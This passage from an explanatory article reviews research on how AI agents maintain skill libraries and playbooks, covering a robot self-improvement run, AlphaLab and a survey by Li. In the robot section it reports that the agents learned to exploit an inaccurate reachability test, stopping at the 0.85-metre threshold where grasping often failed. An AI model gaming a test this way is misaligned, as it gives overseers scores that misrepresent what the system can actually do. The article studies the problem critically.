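| Hermes Agent's curator | Time since last use | It goes into an archive | Losing a skill that is rarely needed or hard to find |
| Claude Code's reading limit | Position in the file | It stays in the file but isn't loaded at the start | Missing a useful lesson near the end |
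| Osmani's audit | The owner's judgment | The owner keeps, changes or deletes it | Misjudging what the agent needs |

Osmani also mentions advice to delete these files every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. Many people hesitate because they fear the agent will get much worse, and they have no easy way to check whether it would. This is one practitioner's account, without measurements, but the fear is reasonable because, without a test, an owner can't tell an instruction that has become unnecessary from one that still prevents a mistake.

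### 57 accepted changes and no success

A skill library can change constantly without helping with its intended task. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes one such case in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. Over several weeks, coding agents tried to improve a robot's skills so that it could put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about 15 steps. The agents examined each failure, proposed a change and tested it.

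Of the 847 proposals made in 123 rounds, 57 passed the tests and entered the library. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at putting an object in a cabinet. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at putting an object in the sink, but some steps had gone wrong in 9 of those, and most of the successes were accidents in which the robot dropped the object and it fell in.

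One skill shows how an entry can grow without getting better. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top, so the agents wrote geometric rules to work it out. They responded to each new failure by adding a rule, never by removing one, and the skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. The agents tried 27 times to fix one version of the problem, and each attempt solved the same one of two recorded scenes and failed on the other. Wang separately tried a different kind of vision model, which identified the correct shelf in all four images tested.

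The long task also made useful changes hard to recognize. Wang calculates the effect of improving one step as:

```
gain in task success =
    chance of reaching the step
  × improvement at that step
  × chance of completing the remaining steps
```

If the robot reaches the grasping step in 10% of attempts and completes the rest of the task after half of its successful grasps, raising the grasp's success rate from 40% to 60% raises the success rate for the whole task by only one percentage point (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50). In the later rounds, 57% of attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and fewer than 1% got through five steps. In round 118, a better grasping skill won its comparisons on new scenes, but the robot failed all 60 attempts that followed, across the three tasks.

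The tests had faults too. Twenty-two changes that entered the library in rounds 40 to 65 had only fixed failures the agents had already seen and made no difference on new scenes. The agents also learned to exploit an inaccurate test that counted any object within 0.85 meters as reachable. The robot would stop at almost exactly that distance, where it often couldn't grasp anything.

The agents' record of past work was also wrong in places. The agents could request a new vision model, but for much of the run the system mistook some of these requests for code changes, tested them as code and recorded them as failed attempts. This happened 88 times. On 15 later occasions, the agents declined to work on the same problem because a request was already on file, although nobody had acted on it. Wang's remedy was to label each idea as rejected after a test, pending, never run, or blocked by a technical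 fault, so that the agents would not treat an untested idea as a failed one.

The robot never called 12 of the 20 external models that the agents installed, including the late ones built to find the top shelf. The agents had put at least the first of these shelf-finding models in a part of the library that no skill used, so their disuse doesn't show whether they would have worked.

This was a single run with no comparison group, and Wang changed both the agents' model and the tests along the way, so it doesn't show that the library's growth caused the failures. The oversized shelf skill looks more like a result of the missing vision model than of growth. People also had to make 113 repairs to the system that tested and recorded the agents' work, about twice the number of changes the agents got accepted.

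*RoboRSI* (2026) reports better results for another robot library, with the number of tasks solved at least once rising from 32 to 71 out of 120 over five rounds of self-revision. But this count can never fall, because a task still counts as solved even if a later version of the library can no longer do it. Each round also retried only the unsolved tasks, so repeated attempts alone would raise the count.

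### Agents that corrected their own playbooks

Records from AlphaLab, a research system from the bank Morgan Stanley, show agents revising their conclusions. In *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents ran up to 50 experiments on a problem, such as training a small language model in 20 minutes. A strategist agent planned the experiments and maintained a playbook that every agent received.

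The playbooks grew quickly during the first 15 experiments. After that, the strategist mostly consolidated and refined them. By the end, Claude Opus 4.6 had written about 2,500 words on training language models, and GPT-5.2 had written about 800 on forecasting traffic.

Opus reversed some of its advice. It first recommended language models with 20 layers, but after several poor results it warned that 14 or more were too many for the time limit. In the traffic project, it initially favored correcting the main model's forecasts after they were produced, and abandoned the idea only after 14 failed experiments, which used more than a quarter of its budget. Agents can therefore correct a bad lesson, at least when every experiment produces a clear score, but the correction may come late.

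Old entries can also stay in place. After 50 experiments, GPT-5.2's playbook still listed 0.9786 as the best verified result for the language model, although the project's best was 0.9697 (lower is better). The strategist may not have verified the better result, but an agent that relied on the entry would have started from the wrong design.

A playbook can also narrow the search too early. Opus concluded after about ten traffic experiments that one type of model was best, and never tried the type that GPT-5.2 favored. It isn't clear whether this did any harm. Hogan and colleagues' main results put Opus slightly ahead, but their appendix includes a much better score for GPT-5.2's approach.

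The researchers also ran the language-model project once without a playbook. That run scored 0.9941, compared with 0.9697 for the main run with a playbook, and they present the difference as a 2.5% benefit. But when they repeated the full system's experiments with GPT-5.2, the five runs averaged 0.994, the same as the run without a playbook. The test therefore provides no evidence that the playbook helped.

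### What researchers measure and leave out

Research on skills is very recent, with 103 of the 124 papers in Li's survey dating from 2026. Most report how often an agent succeeds at the end of an experiment, and only a minority test how results change with the size of the library. Counts of how many entries a system adds, revises, merges and removes are especially scarce, as are measurements of whether its repairs fix the fault. A library's final size doesn't show how much it has changed, since two libraries may both end with 50 skills although one has hardly changed and the other has replaced 200.

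How often an agent uses skills is also a poor measure of how much they help. Li cites SkillFlow-Bench, a set of 166 tasks on which agents write and revise skills as they go. Kimi K2.5 had a skill-use rate of 67% but solved only one more task than it did without skills. GPT-5.3 Codex solved ten fewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 more. A separate test covered 49 public programming skills, of which 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse.

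SkillFlow-Bench tracks the number of skills over time, but it starts a new library for each of its 20 task families, so it can't show what happens when one library serves many kinds of work. AutoRefine, a system in Li's survey, provides fuller evidence of decline. With pruning and merging switched off, its store grew to 4.5 times the size, the utilization of its entries fell from 0.71 to 0.08, and its success rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

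The imbalance extends beyond skills. *Always-On Agents* classifies 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds more research on collecting and retrieving information than on controlling, restoring or removing it. The fewest works cover undoing a change and its effects. The survey isn't meant to be exhaustive, so its counts are only a rough guide to where researchers have put their effort. Products may be ahead of research on undoing changes, since Hermes Agent already lets owners undo individual edits.

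*When the World Is the Test Suite* lists five things that reports on robots rarely state but that readers need to tell progress from decline: the cost of testing, the variation between runs, how often the judge of success is wrong, whether the agent can see or query that judge, and how well results in simulation match the real world. The first four matter just as much for a store of office procedures.

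Li recommends that researchers report success, the number of skills and the quality of retrieval at several points in time, along with counts of each kind of edit. Li also recommends changing the tasks or surroundings during the test and comparing the system with a version that does no maintenance. An owner could already count additions, rewrites and removals from Hermes Agent's log, but would still have to run the same tasks with and without the library to learn whether it helps.
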